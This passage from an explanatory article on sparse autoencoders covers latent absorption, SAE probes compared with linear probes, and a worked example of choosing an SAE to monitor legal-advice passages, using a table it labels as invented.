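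In one SAE for Pythia-160M, a latent for "the" fired on 316 tokens and a latent for possessives such as "whose" fired on 57, with only 7 tokens in common. Adding either latent's decoder direction to the model's activations where neither latent was active raised the score of the same next word, by an average of 0.56 logits for one and 0.61 for the other. A circuit diagram would show these latents as separate causes, although their effects are very similar.

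For circuit analysis, it is therefore worth using a metric like spurious correlation removal (SCR), which tests whether a small number of latents captures a whole concept. The paper also recommends separately checking how well the descriptions of the most dominant latents fit and whether those latents have near-duplicate decoder directions.

Mixed latents are a particular problem for steering, which changes a model's behaviour by artificially activating a latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that SAEs with too low an L0 steer badly because their latents combine features that never occur together in a single token, such as dog, cat, bird and fish.

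### When labels exist

Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with methods that work directly on a model's activations, including logistic regression, a standard linear probe. They used Gemma 2 9B for the main results and repeated the core tests on Llama 3.1 8B. They expected SAEs to help most when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced, labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data. SAE probes gave no consistent advantage in any of these conditions.

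In a direct comparison, SAE probes beat the baselines on only 2.2% of datasets. That share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use every token in a text instead of just the last one, then fell to 8.7% when the baselines could too. SAE probes with a higher L0 did better, and width made little difference.

A test set needs varied examples. For example, one latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French, because the latent didn't fire on the French phrase. The researchers didn't establish whether another latent had taken over, so this may not be absorption, but a monitor that used this latent would have the same kind of gap that absorption causes.

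The position paper by Peng and colleagues attributes results like these to the information an SAE's reconstruction loses from the original activation. It also cites recent results on known concepts that are more encouraging for SAEs, particularly when cost matters, so a probe will not always be the better choice.

Latents can have an advantage over logistic regression when some labels are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues examined a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Three language models classified 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from the label for 25% of them. On those sentences, a single latent matched the vote more often than logistic regression did. The SAE had learned the latent without labels, which probably made the latent less likely to reproduce labelling errors.

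Both main absorption metrics require a linear probe to identify the cases a latent should have caught. Anyone who can measure absorption for a concept therefore already has a probe that detects cases the latent misses. That probe is usually the natural choice for monitoring the concept, unless users need to see what triggered an alarm. First-letter absorption is more useful as a hint about how an SAE treats concepts without labels, but the hint can be wrong because SAE designs rank differently on first letters and on concept families.

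### Choosing an SAE for a monitor

Suppose that a company wants to flag passages in which its model gives legal advice. Human reviewers need to understand each alarm, so the monitor can use at most five latents. The company could choose an SAE as follows:

1. Decide on the measure before training anything. Here it is recall when the monitor raises a false alarm on one harmless passage in 1,000. Estimating such a low rate takes a lot of data, since 20,000 harmless passages would produce only about 20 false alarms.
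2. Label passages that cover many kinds of legal advice, such as tenancy, employment and immigration, in more than one language. Divide them into training, validation and test sets, and keep one kind of advice out of the training set.
3. Train a linear probe on the model's activations as a baseline.
4. Train BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with the same width and training text, at measured L0 values of about 80, 160 and 320. Use several random seeds for each setting.
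5. Select up to five latents from each SAE on the training set, set the alarm threshold on the validation set, and compare recall there.

The table gives invented validation results, averaged over the seeds. "Lowest recall" is the monitor's recall on the kind of advice it misses most often, and absorption is measured on the first-letter task.

| L0 | Design | Recall | Lowest recall | Absorption | Explanation score | Variance explained |
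|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | BatchTopK | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 74% |
| 80 | Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 72% |
| 160 | BatchTopK | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 79% |
| 160 | Matryoshka | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 78% |
| 320 | BatchTopK | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 83% |
| 320 | Matryoshka | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 82% |

The BatchTopK SAE at an L0 of 80 has the best explanation score, but it misses about four-fifths of one kind of advice. The Matryoshka SAE at an L0 of 320 does best on absorption. Its latents fire so broadly that the company has to raise the alarm threshold to limit false alarms, which lowers recall. BatchTopK has the best reconstruction at every L0.

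The company should choose the Matryoshka SAE at 160, which has the highest recall both overall and on the hardest kind of advice. If the validation set contains 1,000 passages with legal advice, the SAE's recall has a standard error of about 0.012, so its lead over the next best SAE is larger than sampling noise would explain. The company should also check that the lead holds across seeds.

Next, the company should read the passages that the chosen monitor missed. If another latent fires on many of them, it may be an absorbing latent that belongs among the five. After any change to the five, the company should reset the threshold on the validation set, then run the monitor and the linear probe once on the test set. If the probe catches many more cases than the monitor, the company can raise alarms with the probe and use the SAE's latents to help reviewers understand them.
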